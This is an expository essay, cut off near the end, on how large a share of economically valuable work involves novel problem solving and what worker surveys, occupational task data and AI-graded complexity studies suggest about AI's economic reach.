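# How much economically valuable work is novel problem solving, and what the answer means for AI

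## What counts as novel work, and why the share matters

Novel problem solving is work on problems that no known solution fits. Most people spend at least part of their working day applying methods that they or others already have, as when a plumber clears a drain or an accountant closes the books. How much of the economy's work is of each kind has become a practical question because of artificial intelligence (AI). Today's AI systems learn from huge collections of text, images and computer code that people have produced, and many observers doubt that such systems can do more than rework that material. In their view, AI may take over many routine tasks but will not transform an economy.

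If nearly all paid work consists of problems that someone has already solved, a machine that reworks known answers could do nearly all of it, and the doubt would matter much less. But even a small novel part could limit what the machine could produce if everything else depends on it. A drug company can automate its filing, statistics and packaging, but without a new compound it still has nothing new to sell. Finding the compound is a bottleneck task, meaning one that limits total output because nobody can skip it or replace it by doing more of other tasks.

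In their introduction to the 2025 conference volume *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek say that firms design most workflows so that nobody has to solve a non-routine problem. They say this as part of an economic argument and give no count to support it. If they are right, firms may have designed work this way because good problem solvers are scarce and expensive. The economists expect firms to redesign their workflows once AI makes such solvers plentiful. A low share of novel work today could therefore reflect the price of solving problems as much as the need for it.

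Familiar work can also be hard for a machine to take over, as Garicano (2025) shows with radiology in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*. By 2017 some AI models beat radiologists on certain benchmarks, yet in 2025 demand and wages for radiologists were at record highs, because real cases vary and legal liability keeps a person involved in each one. The familiar share of work is at best an upper limit on how much an AI that can solve only familiar problems could do alone.

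### Routine, familiar, recombined, novel

Economists usually start with routine tasks. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) defines a task as routine if a worker or a computer can do it by following explicit rules. Looking up a payroll deduction in a table is routine in this sense because someone can write down the rules in advance. Later studies of occupations adopted the paper's framework.

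Familiar problems are a broader category than routine ones. A problem is familiar if its solution, or a close variant of it, is already on record or known to practitioners. A doctor who recognizes shingles from a rash is solving a familiar problem, but not a routine one, because the doctor could not write out rules that would let a clerk do the same. The distinction matters for AI because conventional software could not do most work that lacked explicit rules, while machine learning relies on examples, which are plentiful for familiar problems.

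Terminology varies across the literature. In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) call knowledge work "routine" whenever it applies existing knowledge, including when a medical resident works through a standard list of possible diagnoses. Such work is familiar, but much of it is not routine in the older sense. Their example of a "genius" worker, by contrast, is a specialist who faces an unusual case.

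Complexity is different from novelty. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) sorts tasks by the knowledge they require, the clarity of the goal, their dependence on other tasks and the context they demand, and calls a task complex if it scores high on at least three of the four. None of these criteria is novelty. A hospital's budget is complex even though it is prepared every year, and an unsolved puzzle can have a clear goal and need no context. The review also found that over 70% of the experiments on AI and productivity used simple tasks, so these experiments offer little guidance on complex work and probably less on novel work.

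Recombination falls between familiar and novel work. It means solving a problem by putting known parts or methods together, whether or not anyone has used that combination before. A recombination can be as trivial as a spreadsheet that joins two standard formulas or as important as Gutenberg's printing press, which combined the kind of screw press winemakers used with the metal casting goldsmiths practiced. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), an economic model of research, represents knowledge as a network in which fields that are further apart are harder to combine. Distance alone does not distinguish valuable combinations from merely odd ones.

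A problem is novel if no known solution or ready combination of known solutions fits it. The word "ready" leaves room for judgment, and the model in *Genius on Demand* suggests that this judgment depends partly on how much error the situation tolerates. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb place questions along a line on which only one question has a known answer. A worker who applies existing knowledge to a question at distance *d* from that one makes a guess with variance *d*. The guess is worth 1 − *d*/*q*, where *q* is the tolerance for error, and beyond *d* = *q* it is better not to answer. A genius works out the exact answer at a cost of η*d*², where η is the difficulty of creating new knowledge. For the same question at distance 0.2, existing knowledge yields half the full value if the tolerance is 0.4 and nothing if it is 0.2. Similarly, a mechanic may reasonably assume that a strange rattle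 in a lawnmower has the same cause as last year's, but not make that assumption about an aircraft engine. Real fields have many known answers and no agreed measure of distance, so the model is useful for thinking about the boundary of novel work but can't be used to locate it.

### New to whom, at what grain, weighted by what

The novelty share is the fraction of work that consists of novel problems. Anyone who estimates it makes three choices, sometimes without stating them.

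Whether a problem counts as novel depends partly on whose knowledge is used as the standard. In the model of organizations that Garicano uses, a worker with knowledge *z* solves a fraction *z* of the problems that come in and passes the rest to someone who knows more. If *z* is 0.8, one problem in five is new to the worker, but the more knowledgeable colleague may already know how to solve most of those. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, uses the firm as the standard. Its guidelines for innovation statistics define a business innovation as a product or process that differs significantly from the firm's own previous ones, so a bakery that takes its first online orders this year could qualify. Under a much stricter standard, a problem is novel only if it is new to the world.

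For AI, the relevant body of knowledge is the model's training data, which matches none of these. A trade secret can be decades old inside a firm and absent from the data, while a question that baffles a new employee may appear there thousands of times. It is also hard to tell from a model's correct answer whether it recalled a method or worked one out. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb retell an anecdote that shows the same difficulty with a person. The mathematician John von Neumann was asked how far a fly travels as it shuttles between two approaching bicycles. The trick is to notice that the bicycles meet after one hour, so a fly that travels at 15 miles per hour covers 15 miles. Von Neumann answered instantly, and the questioner assumed that he knew the trick, but he replied that he had summed the infinite series.

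Whether work counts as novel depends partly on grain, the size of the piece being examined. Small pieces, such as single lines of code, tend to look familiar, just as the words in a new book are already in the dictionary. But almost any large project contains something that nobody involved has met before. The sensible grain is probably the piece of work that someone would hand over whole to a colleague or a machine.

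The remaining choice is whether to use a simple count or to weight the work by hours, wages or the value of the result. An invented example shows how far these choices can move the figure. An engineer at a small consultancy works a 40-hour week and completes 20 tasks. Nineteen are routine for the firm. The other is fixing a vibration in a client's pump, a problem nobody at the firm has seen before. It takes 12 hours and accounts for $6,000 of the week's $10,000 fee. Ten of the 12 hours go on standard measurements and drawings, and two on working out a remedy. An engineer abroad has already published the same remedy.

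| New to whom | Grain and weight | Novel part | Novelty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | Tasks, by count | 1 of 20 | 5% |
| The firm | Tasks, by hours | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| The firm | Tasks, by value | $6,000 of $10,000 | 60% |
| The firm | Steps within tasks, by hours | 2 of 40 | 5% |
| The firm | The week as one project | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| The world | Any | None | 0% |

If the published remedy is in an AI model's training data, the share for that model is also zero, even though the firm considers the pump its hardest job of the week.

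Weighting tasks by value is the most interesting approach but the least reliable. The example splits the fee by convention. Without the remedy the client might have paid nothing for the pump work, but without the drawings nobody could have built the remedy, so each could be credited with the full $6,000. Whenever tasks depend on one another in this way, their separate contributions add up to more than the total value, so someone has to choose a rule for dividing it. Greater novelty also does not reliably mean greater value. In the model of Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, the genius's advantage over the routine worker peaks at the edge of what existing knowledge can handle, or somewhat short of it, and shrinks beyond that point because the cost of new knowledge keeps rising.

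### Interpolation and generalization

Critics of AI often say that it only interpolates. They usually mean, loosely, that its answers lie close to or between examples in its training data. The word comes from mathematics. Someone who knows the temperature at noon and at two o'clock can interpolate the temperature at one o'clock. Estimating the temperature at midnight from the same readings would be extrapolation, which is riskier.

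Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, took the geometric definition literally. They treated each training example as a point with one dimension for every number that describes it, so a small gray image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions. The smallest convex shape that contains all the points is their convex hull. A new example counts as interpolation if it falls inside the hull and extrapolation if it falls outside. In two or three dimensions, most new points fall inside if there are plenty of examples, but in hundreds of dimensions almost none do. According to a theorem that the paper cites, if points are spread evenly through a ball of *d* dimensions, it takes about 2^(*d*/2)/*d* examples before a new point is likely to fall inside the hull. That is roughly 50 examples for 20 dimensions and 11 trillion for 100.

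The cause is that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies close to its surface, which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also describes. The outermost 5% of a disc's radius holds about a tenth of its area. In a ball of 100 dimensions, the same outer layer holds more than 99% of the volume. Almost every new point is therefore extreme in some respect, and much the same is true of real images. Balestriero and colleagues examined the 512-dimensional internal representation that a trained network forms of ImageNet, a collection with a million training images. When they kept 10 of those dimensions, 90% of new images fell inside the hull, but when they kept 30, only 1% did.

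By this test, a program that reads handwritten digits almost perfectly is extrapolating nearly all the time, which the critics cannot have meant. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the earlier paper had drawn the hull in the wrong space. He compressed the internal activity of small image classifiers to eight or even four dimensions and found that they still classified about as well, and that most new images fell inside the hull in this compressed space. More usefully, closeness to a training example tracked accuracy better than membership of the hull did, and the better networks showed this pattern more strongly. The networks were small and sorted images into only ten categories, so the result may not carry over to large language models. Both papers conclude, though, that being inside or outside the hull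 is a poor guide to whether a model will get the answer right.

The word "novel" also needs care because an answer can lie close to the training data without being in it. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026), a philosophical paper, establishes this with a geometric argument that a generative model can reach vastly more outputs than its training set contains, all consistent with the structure it has learned. An AI that "only interpolates" might therefore manage a good deal of recombination. The paper itself treats reaching these outputs as a way of producing knowledge distinct from both reasoning and recombination, but its argument gives no reason to think that they solve problems anyone would pay to have solved.

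Generalization, meaning good performance on problems unlike those in the training data, is the more useful idea because it lets researchers test the doubt about AI. They can measure how quickly success rates fall as problems become less like the training examples.

### Transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" has two main senses, one of which concerns results. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2024 draft by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, recounts that the writer Holden Karnofsky applied the term to AI that brings about a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, but much faster. The same three economists later set a numerical threshold in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025). According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), it is total factor productivity, or output per unit of all inputs combined, growing at least three to five times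 as fast as its historical average. If productivity had been growing at 1% a year, it would need to grow at 3% to 5%, and would double in 14 to 23 years instead of 70. The 2024 draft also mentions a more demanding threshold of 30% annual growth in total output, about ten times the average of the industrial age.

The other sense concerns ability. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses the term only for AI that lets machines perform every economically valuable task better than people. Weaker definitions set a percentage, such as 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs, but the list of tasks keeps changing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues observe that machines have probably taken over more than 80% of the work people did in 1800, yet people still have jobs. A forum post, *Will we ever run out of new jobs*, argues that people will keep finding new tasks to move to until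 AI surpasses them at solving novel problems without prior knowledge.

The growth definition is better for studying novel work, because an AI that does everything better than people solves novel problems by definition. Whether an AI confined to familiar problems could multiply the growth rate is an open question, and the answer may depend on the period. If such an AI doubled output over ten years by taking over familiar work, it would add about 7% a year, enough to pass the lower threshold. That growth would then stop unless something else sustained it, which in economists' models of long-run growth is usually new ideas.

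## Asking workers how often they face hard or unforeseen problems

The simplest way to find out how much of people's work is novel is to ask them. Two large international surveys come close. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills has a question about complex problems, and the European Working Conditions Survey has questions about unforeseen problems, complex tasks and learning new things. Both are mainly for studying skills and job quality, so the answers are only indirect evidence of novelty.

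### Problems that take half an hour

The Survey of Adult Skills is mainly a two-hour test of literacy, numeracy and problem solving, but people also fill in a questionnaire about how often they do various things at work. Its only question on problem solving is how often they usually face "complex problems that take at least 30 minutes to find a good solution". Answers score 1 for never, 2 for less than once a month, 3 for monthly but not weekly, 4 for weekly but not daily, and 5 for every day.

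The OECD's *How Workers Use, or Don’t Use, their Skills in the Workplace* (2026) analyzes 2023 survey answers from workers aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. On average, they reported facing hard or unforeseen problems less than once a week, and only 13% reported facing them every day. The OECD notes that this conflicts with the common assumption that modern jobs constantly demand analytical reasoning. It is also consistent with the claim by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek that firms design most workflows to avoid non-routine problems.

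The weekly average may mislead because it appears to be an average of scores, which do not rise in proportion to the number of problems. Suppose one worker meets a complex problem every workday and another never does. Their average score is 3, the same as for somebody who meets one or two a month, but they meet an average of two and a half a week. At five a week each, the 13% of workers who meet complex problems daily contribute about 0.65 problems a week to the average across all workers. If another 35% met one a week, the true average would be one a week even if everyone else met none. The 13% figure is the better one to remember because it does not depend on averaging scores.

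New Zealand ranks first on this question, and workers in the United States and England also report complex problems relatively often. Roughly as one would expect, managers, professionals and technicians use cognitive skills more than machine operators or people in elementary occupations such as cleaning. Among workers with the same occupation and literacy score, those with a degree or similar qualification report complex problems notably more often than those who stopped at the end of secondary school. Employers may give graduates harder cases, and graduates may also have a different idea of what counts as complex. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

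Workers in firms with more than 1,000 employees scored about 0.27 points higher than those in the smallest firms, after the OECD adjusted for occupation, industry, education and other characteristics. The OECD suggests this is because large firms are more hierarchical and bureaucratic, and so need more documentation and coordination. If that is right, some of these half-hour problems are administrative, such as getting a purchase approved by three departments. Such problems are complex but hardly novel, since the firm has probably handled similar purchases before.

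For 27 of the countries, the OECD can compare the 2023 answers with those from the survey's first cycle, which most of them ran in 2011 and 2012. On average, workers now report complex problems more often, with large increases in Ireland, New Zealand and Estonia and small declines in Italy and Poland. Most of the change in how people use their skills happened within occupations rather than through a shift toward more demanding jobs. Computer use grew far more consistently across countries than problem solving did, so greater computer use does not seem to lead automatically to harder problems.

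### Learning, monotony and workers' own ideas

Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on living and working conditions, has run the European Working Conditions Survey since 1990. Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* (2025) describes the latest round, in which interviewers spoke to 36,644 people aged 16 to 74 in 35 countries between February and November 2024. They interviewed people face to face, at home or on neutral ground, so that managers could not overhear. Anyone who had worked for pay or profit for at least an hour in the previous week could take part.

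Workers described more stimulating work in the European survey than in the OECD's. In Eurofound's *Trends in job quality*, which gives early results for the 27 EU countries, 76% of workers said that their job involved learning new things. The share ranged from 92% among professionals to 40% in elementary occupations. Overall, 77% of workers said that they could apply their own ideas at work at least sometimes.

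| What workers reported | Share of workers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Complex problems of at least 30 minutes, every day | 13% | OECD, 2023 |
| Monotonous tasks | 48% | Eurofound, 2024 |
| Learning new things | 76% | Eurofound, 2024 |
| Applying their own ideas, at least sometimes | 77% | Eurofound, 2024 |

The figure for monotonous tasks comes from a Eurofound press release, *Europe’s workers value safety, trust and well-being*, which puts the share at 40% in 1995. The EU had 15 members then and has 27 now, so a change in who answered may explain part of the rise. The shares for monotony and learning add up to 124%, so at least 24% of workers reported both. A warehouse worker, for example, can spend most of a shift moving boxes and still have to learn a new scanning system. Calling a whole job "routine" or "creative" is therefore a poor guide to how much of its work is novel.

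Learning new things is also weak evidence of novel work, because a worker can usually learn something only if somebody else already knows it. A worker learning to use a new scanning system, for example, can read the manual. New technology often requires this kind of learning. Eurofound reports that in the 2024 survey, 40% of workers said technology had added tasks to their role and 30% said it had removed some. The added tasks were new to the worker and perhaps to the firm, but many other firms had probably bought the same software.

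Eurofound also found that since 2010, workers have gained better access to training and more opportunities to use and develop their skills. But they have become less able to apply their own ideas and less involved in improving how their organization works. This could mean that more people are learning methods chosen by someone else, and that ordinary jobs involve less invention, though the survey's questions are too general to establish this.

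In its highlights of the *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, Eurofound reports that the share of workers who perform complex tasks differs by 49 percentage points between the highest and lowest occupations, and the share who make difficult decisions by 62 points. Interviewers still ask about solving unforeseen problems, and Eurofound counts the answers toward its index of skills and discretion, but the highlights don't give the share of workers who solve such problems.

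The highlights also bear on why hard problems might be uncommon. Only 43% of workers said that they had enough opportunities to use their skills and knowledge, and 30% considered themselves overskilled for their job. If firms kept difficult problems away from most employees because good problem solvers are scarce, we would expect fewer employees to report unused skills. The unused skills may not help with solving problems, though. A bank clerk who speaks fluent Portuguese may have no use for it at work and be no better than anyone else at tracing an accounting error. Still, hard problems may be uncommon because most of what customers want does not require anybody to solve one, rather than because good problem solvers are scarce.

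### A low bar and a high one

Much of the apparent disagreement between the surveys comes from their wording. Even a familiar problem can be "unforeseen". A waiter whose card reader fails has an unforeseen problem, and so does a hairdresser whose client turns up 40 minutes late. Both solve it on their own, and both have solved it before. The question also has no minimum frequency or duration, so someone who meets one such problem a year can truthfully say that the job involves them, and we should expect most workers to say so.

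Half an hour is a high threshold, and it is the wrong one for jobs where people have to solve new problems quickly. A surgeon who finds unexpected bleeding has seconds to decide what to do. Teachers deal all day with questions and behavior they could not have predicted, but few of these leave time for half an hour's thought. In the OECD's ranking of the 12 skills that workers use in each industry, problem solving comes 11th in education and fifth in real estate. The ranks compare skills within an industry, so they do not mean that estate agents solve more problems than teachers. Teachers' answers also do not mean that teachers rarely face new problems.

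A more basic gap is that neither survey question covers whether someone else already knew the solution. The consultancy engineer with the vibrating pump could report it as an unforeseen problem in one survey and a complex problem in the other, even though the remedy was already in print. An office worker who spends 40 minutes on a printer fault that a colleague fixed last week could do the same. The surveys therefore measure at most what is new to the worker, and often only what is slow or inconvenient.

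Interviewers could narrow this gap fairly easily by asking people to recall the last problem that took them more than half an hour and say whether the solution came from a colleague, a manual, a web search or their own reasoning. Most people could probably remember. The question would still miss existing solutions that the worker never found, but it would separate many familiar problems from the rest.

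### From how often to how much

Even a perfectly worded question about frequency would not give the novelty share, because it leaves out how long each problem takes. For example, 13% of workers face a complex problem every day. If each of them spends 30 minutes of an eight-hour day on such problems, that is about 6% of their time and 0.8% of the whole workforce's hours. If they spend the entire day on them, the share of the workforce's hours is 13%. Both figures would still need to be raised to count workers who face complex problems weekly or monthly, and lowered to exclude complex problems that are familiar.

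The scale works worst for people whose problems are most likely to be novel. A chemist who spends a year trying to make one reaction work has met one complex problem that year. Read literally, the question calls for the answer "less than once a month", the same answer as a cashier who once spent an afternoon correcting a mistaken refund. But the chemist may instead answer "every day", having worked on the problem daily. Both answers are reasonable, and the survey does not record which reading a person chose.

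Part-time work also distorts the answers. Part-time workers scored 0.41 points lower than comparable full-time workers on the OECD's question, and they scored lower on nearly every other skill too. Employers may well give them simpler work, but someone who works two days a week will also meet fewer problems than a colleague who does the same work five days a week. A count of problems per week therefore depends on how much people work as well as how novel their work is.

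Some surveys measure how much time workers spend on a type of task, not how often they do it. AllThatStatsNOW's *Aggregated structure of work tasks*, a catalog of statistical tables from the EU's Labour Force Survey, lists results from 2022 questions on job skills. The results group employed people by the working time they spend on cognitive tasks. Time is a much better measure than frequency for estimating a share of work, but this category is too broad because it includes tasks that are usually familiar, such as checking invoices.

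Workers also have to judge which problems count as complex, and they may not do so consistently. *Which skills are used where*, the opening chapter of the OECD's 2026 report, explains that the survey asks mostly about frequency because people recall it more easily and objectively, whereas how complex a task seems depends on the situation and on personal judgment. Asking about frequency makes sense for reading manuals or writing reports, but the problem-solving question includes the word "complex", which brings back the subjectivity that the OECD wanted to avoid. The OECD also combines several questions to make its measures of most other skills more robust, but it has only one question for problem solving.

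Experience probably biases workers' answers. An electrician in the first year of training might need an hour to work out why a circuit keeps tripping, while one with 20 years of experience finds the cause in five minutes and doesn't think of it as a problem. The trainee reports more complex problems, although both face identical faults. Consistent with this, OECD data show that reported learning at work declines steadily with age. The OECD attributes the decline to fewer training opportunities or lower motivation, but older workers may also have encountered most of the problems before. Researchers can partly avoid this bias by using expert ratings of whole occupations, which don't depend on how an individual worker feels about the job.

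Even so, for most jobs the 13% is probably a generous estimate of how many workers knowingly face something novel every day, because a problem that no known solution fits will usually take more than half an hour. The main exceptions are quick improvisation and year-long research. Research is a small part of employment but may drive a large part of growth. For the rest of the workforce, these answers could miss a large amount of daily novel problem solving only if workers misreported in some strange pattern.

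Future rounds will be harder to compare with this one because the time it takes to find a solution depends on the tools available. Eurofound's *A new world of work* reports that only 12% of European workers used generative AI in their job in 2024, a year after the OECD collected its answers. If an AI assistant can now suggest in two minutes a fix that used to take 40 minutes to find, workers will report fewer complex problems even where the problems have not changed.

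## Classifying occupations by routine and expert tasks

Governments publish detailed descriptions of what people in each occupation do, and economists have long used them to estimate how much work machines could take over. Worker surveys can give a trainee electrician and a veteran different ratings, a problem these descriptions avoid by covering the occupation as a whole. But researchers have used them to study whether work follows rules, how specialized it is and how much judgment it takes, all of which overlap only partly with novelty.

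### Routine and non-routine tasks

Autor and colleagues developed the best-known framework in 2003 to explain why firms that adopted computers employed more college graduates. They compared the computer to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following instructions on punched cards. Computers are far faster and more versatile, but in 2003 they still mostly followed instructions that somebody had written in advance. Autor and colleagues therefore expected computers to replace workers in routine tasks and make workers more productive at solving problems and communicating.

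The framework also separates cognitive tasks from manual ones. Bookkeeping is routine and cognitive, while moving a windshield into place on an assembly line is routine and manual. Driving through city traffic is manual but not routine. Non-routine cognitive tasks can be analytic, such as quantitative reasoning, or interactive, such as managing people.

The economists took their data from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, in which examiners from the US Department of Labor rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 dimensions after observing people at work. They chose one rating to represent each type of task.

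| Type of task | Rating that stands in for it | Change in average score, 1970–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | Mathematical reasoning | +6.8 |
| Non-routine interactive | Directing, controlling and planning activities | +11.5 |
| Routine cognitive | Working to set limits, tolerances or standards | −8.7 |
| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | −4.3 |
| Non-routine manual | Eye-hand-foot coordination | Slow decline |

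The original ratings had no natural scale, so a 4 did not mean twice as much as a 2. The economists replaced each rating with its percentile rank among US workers in 1960, which made the 1960 average 50 for every type of task. They then applied the same scores to later employment data. If a tenth of all workers moved from occupations ranked 20 for analytic tasks to occupations ranked 80, the average analytic score would rise by 6 points. The scores show which way work was shifting, but a rise of 6.8 points does not mean that analytic tasks took up 6.8% more of the working day.

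Both kinds of routine task became more common during the 1960s, before computers spread, and then declined. Industries with more routine work in 1960 also adopted computers faster. An industry whose routine share was 10 percentage points higher in 1960 ranked about 19 points higher in computer use by 1997. For the figures in the table, the economists assumed that each occupation's tasks stayed as they were in 1977. When they also allowed for changes within occupations, the shift away from routine cognitive work was even clearer.

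*Expertise*, a more recent paper by Autor and Thompson, comes closer to giving a share. They had GPT-4.1, a language model, label task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 as mainly abstract, routine or manual. They checked 100 of the labels by hand and agreed with 89. The routine share of descriptions fell from 50% to 32%, but only from 42% to 36% when they weighted occupations by employment. A routine task cannot be a novel problem, because its rules already exist. On the weighted 2018 figure, novel problems could therefore make up at most about 64% of tasks, a limit too high to be of much use.

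### Why non-routine work is often familiar

The limit is so high because "non-routine" covers every task whose rules nobody has managed to write down. Autor and colleagues' examples include driving in traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a check. Millions of people do such things every day without meeting a problem that is new to them. The economists quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi, "We can know more than we can tell," to explain why few people could write out how they do these tasks.

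What counts as non-routine therefore depends on what programmers can do. In 2003, the economists noted that pattern-recognition software was under development but had played little part in the computer revolution. City driving was no more novel for people then than it is now, but such software has since learned to do it from examples. According to *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026), the robotaxi company Waymo provides more than 450,000 paid rides a week.

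Standard diagnosis, such as recognizing shingles from a rash, is also non-routine but familiar. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga describe much professional judgment as matching the current case to past ones. As an illustration, they suggest that an experienced heating technician may see a few hundred distinct faults over a few thousand service calls. If so, each fault comes up about ten times on average, and most calls involve a fault the technician has seen before.

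The ratings also have little to do with novelty. An actuary who applies standard formulas all day needs a lot of mathematics, and a manager who draws up the same staff schedule every month does a lot of planning. The interactive score rose most between 1970 and 1998, which could mean only that more people were managing others. So the growth of non-routine work since 1970 is not good evidence that novel work has grown.

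### Scoring expertise by rare words

Autor and Thompson measure how specialized a task is, whether or not it follows rules. They define expertise as the ability to perform particular tasks, which earns higher pay when few people have it. Their measure uses the vocabulary of a task description, not its meaning. It assumes that specialists coin words to save time. Two economists at a conference will say "elasticity", but if they meet on a plane they will use a longer, plainer phrase until they learn they share a profession. If the writers of job descriptions use a technical term only when they can hardly avoid it, its presence is a sign of expertise.

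The economists start with a guide to word frequency in American educational texts. Each word has a score of 10 × (log₁₀ *U* + 4), where *U* is its frequency per million words, adjusted for how widely it appears across subjects. "Luminance" occurs about once in ten million words and scores 30.5, while "color" is roughly a thousand times more common and scores 61. Subtracting these from 100 gives expertise scores of 69.5 and 39. The adjustment separates specialist words from other rare words. "Pernicious" is uncommon but appears in journalism, law and medicine, so it reveals little about the writer's field. A task's expertise is the average score of its words, leaving out words such as "the", and an occupation's expertise is the average across its tasks.

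The method produces some odd results. "Mop" is rare in print and would count as expert vocabulary, so the economists correct the scores with a list of words that most ten-year-olds know. Managers score too low because their descriptions use vague phrases such as "improve efficiency". Even after the corrections, dental assistants score higher than computer scientists. Still, the scores predict pay well across 303 occupations. Occupations one standard deviation higher in expertise paid about 18% more in 1980 and 36% more in 2018.

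The economists' main example compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks. In 1980, both did many routine tasks that computers later took over. Accounting clerks lost relatively simple tasks, such as recording transactions and reconciling bank statements, and the work that remained involved more problem-solving and specialized knowledge. For inventory clerks, computers took over some of the hardest parts of the job, such as compiling inventories and computing prices, which left them to count, stock and weigh goods.

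| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly wage, 1980 | Real hourly wage, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson explain the contrast by who can do the remaining work. When automation removes the easy tasks from a job, fewer people qualify for it and those who do earn more. When it removes the hard tasks, more people can enter and wages fall. The same pattern appears across occupations, where a rise in expertise of a tenth of a standard deviation predicts wages about 2% higher and employment about 5% lower, relative to other occupations and with the number of tasks held constant. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employment may also have fallen because more productive clerks met all the demand for their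 work.

Expert tasks are ones that few people can do, whether or not they are novel. Filling a cavity is a familiar problem for a dentist, but it pays well because few people can do it. Similarly, "Thread wire or cable through ducts or conduits" is a standard job for an electrician, but most other people shouldn't attempt it. Conversely, a child-care worker may have to calm a child when none of the usual tricks work, which could be a novel problem but would not score as expert.

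The distinction matters for AI because a job's share of novel work is not enough to predict how AI will change it. If AI takes over the familiar cognitive tasks, workers in one job may be left with the hard cases, while workers in another job with the same share may be left with manual tasks such as carrying boxes.

### Grading tasks by complexity

The George Washington University working paper by Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga comes closer to measuring novelty, because its highest grade is for work that creates new knowledge. The researchers split the tasks in O*NET, the US government database that succeeded the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, into 23,850 task-activity pairs across 923 occupations. For example, "Diagnose and repair heating systems" becomes two pairs, one for diagnosis and one for repair, because they require different abilities.

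They grade each item from C0 to C4 for cognitive complexity, based mainly on how much a manual could help the worker. They estimate how much labor time each grade accounts for by combining employment figures with O*NET ratings of each task's frequency and importance.

| Grade | Definition | Share of US labor time |
|---|---|---|
| C0, self-evident | What to do is obvious, so a manual would be pointless | 6.4% |
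| C1, procedural | Someone could write a complete manual | 44.6% |
| C2, contextual judgment | A manual can give guidelines, but the worker must weigh options | 42.7% |
| C3, expert synthesis | Only a specialist can do it, even if others have a good reference book | 6.3% |
| C4, discovery or creation | The worker produces a method, theory or framework that others can adopt | 0.1% |

For someone who works 2,000 hours a year, 0.1% is two hours and 6.3% is about 126 hours. C3 and C4 together make up 6.4% of labor time, which is within the 0.8% to 13% of working hours that the OECD survey implied for people who face complex problems every day.

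But neither grade is the same as novelty. A neurologist's hundredth stroke patient can require a specialist without posing a novel problem. C4 is closer to novelty, but it leaves out solutions that nobody else will use. An engineer who works out why a one-of-a-kind machine keeps jamming has solved a novel problem, but may have produced nothing other engineers can adopt.

The paper's headline figure is 40.2%, the share of labor time spent on tasks within AI's reach, meaning that AI could at least halve the time a worker spends on them. These tasks are graded C0 to C2, are entirely digital, and face no professional or legal barrier. The abstract describes all of them as within the reach of current AI, but the paper's March 2026 timetable lists only the C0 and C1 tasks, 16.2% of labor time, as reachable "now" and puts the full 40.2% about a year away.

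Familiar work, graded C0 to C2, makes up 93.7% of labor time, not 40.2%. Most of the gap between the two figures comes from physical work, and the rest comes from professional standards and laws. By this measure, hard thinking is a much smaller obstacle to AI than physical work. Hard thinking is somewhat more common in digital work, where C3 and C4 account for about 8% of the time. The researchers also consider C3 a debatable boundary, because they think AI's results in research-level mathematics are consistent with that grade.

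### When language models do the grading

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga used three language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, rather than people to grade the 23,850 items. All three received the same instructions of about 5,200 words. When their grades differed, the researchers showed each model the others' reasoning, had it grade the item again, and took the majority grade. A full run costs less than $100, so other researchers can easily repeat it.

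The results are only fairly stable. The researchers ran the whole process three times on 420 tasks, and on average two runs agreed on the complexity grade 85.6% of the time. Many disagreements were between C1 and C2, which matters little here. But for 2,201 items (9% of the total), the models initially disagreed about the line between C2 and C3. Only 6.3% of labor time ended up in C3, so settling these disagreements differently could change that figure a lot.

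Even perfect agreement would not show that the grades were right, because the models learned from similar text and may share the same mistakes. Their grades also rest on written accounts of jobs rather than experience doing them. The researchers found that models tend to overrate tasks in prestigious occupations, so the instructions include reminders that dictating notes is C0 work even when a surgeon does it. They checked the physical and regulatory ratings against outside data, such as licensing records, but had no comparable test of the complexity grades.

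Job descriptions cover types of task rather than particular cases, a more basic problem that replacing the models with human experts would not solve. The paper grades a chiropractor's task of diagnosing medical conditions as C3, whether the patient has ordinary back pain or something no one has seen before. Descriptions focus on what recurs across an occupation, but a novel problem may occur only once. Descriptions also go out of date. O*NET still listed darkroom film development among photographers' skills more than a decade after it became commercially obsolete.

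The 0.1% figure probably underestimates the novelty share, because odd cases and one-off solutions also occur in the lower grades. The 6.4% for C3 and C4 is better read as a rough measure of how much work needs a specialist.

### New jobs and new problems

Fixed descriptions are especially bad at capturing work that is just emerging. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) study such work using the US Census Bureau's index of job titles. The bureau adds a title when enough people report it as their occupation. It added "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018.

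Earlier researchers had to guess how many people held the new jobs. If 10 of the 200 titles in an occupation were new, they assumed that 5% of its workers held them. The 2026 paper instead matches people's own written descriptions of their jobs to the index. By this method, 18% of US workers from 2011 to 2023 held jobs introduced since 1970, according to a summary by the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative.

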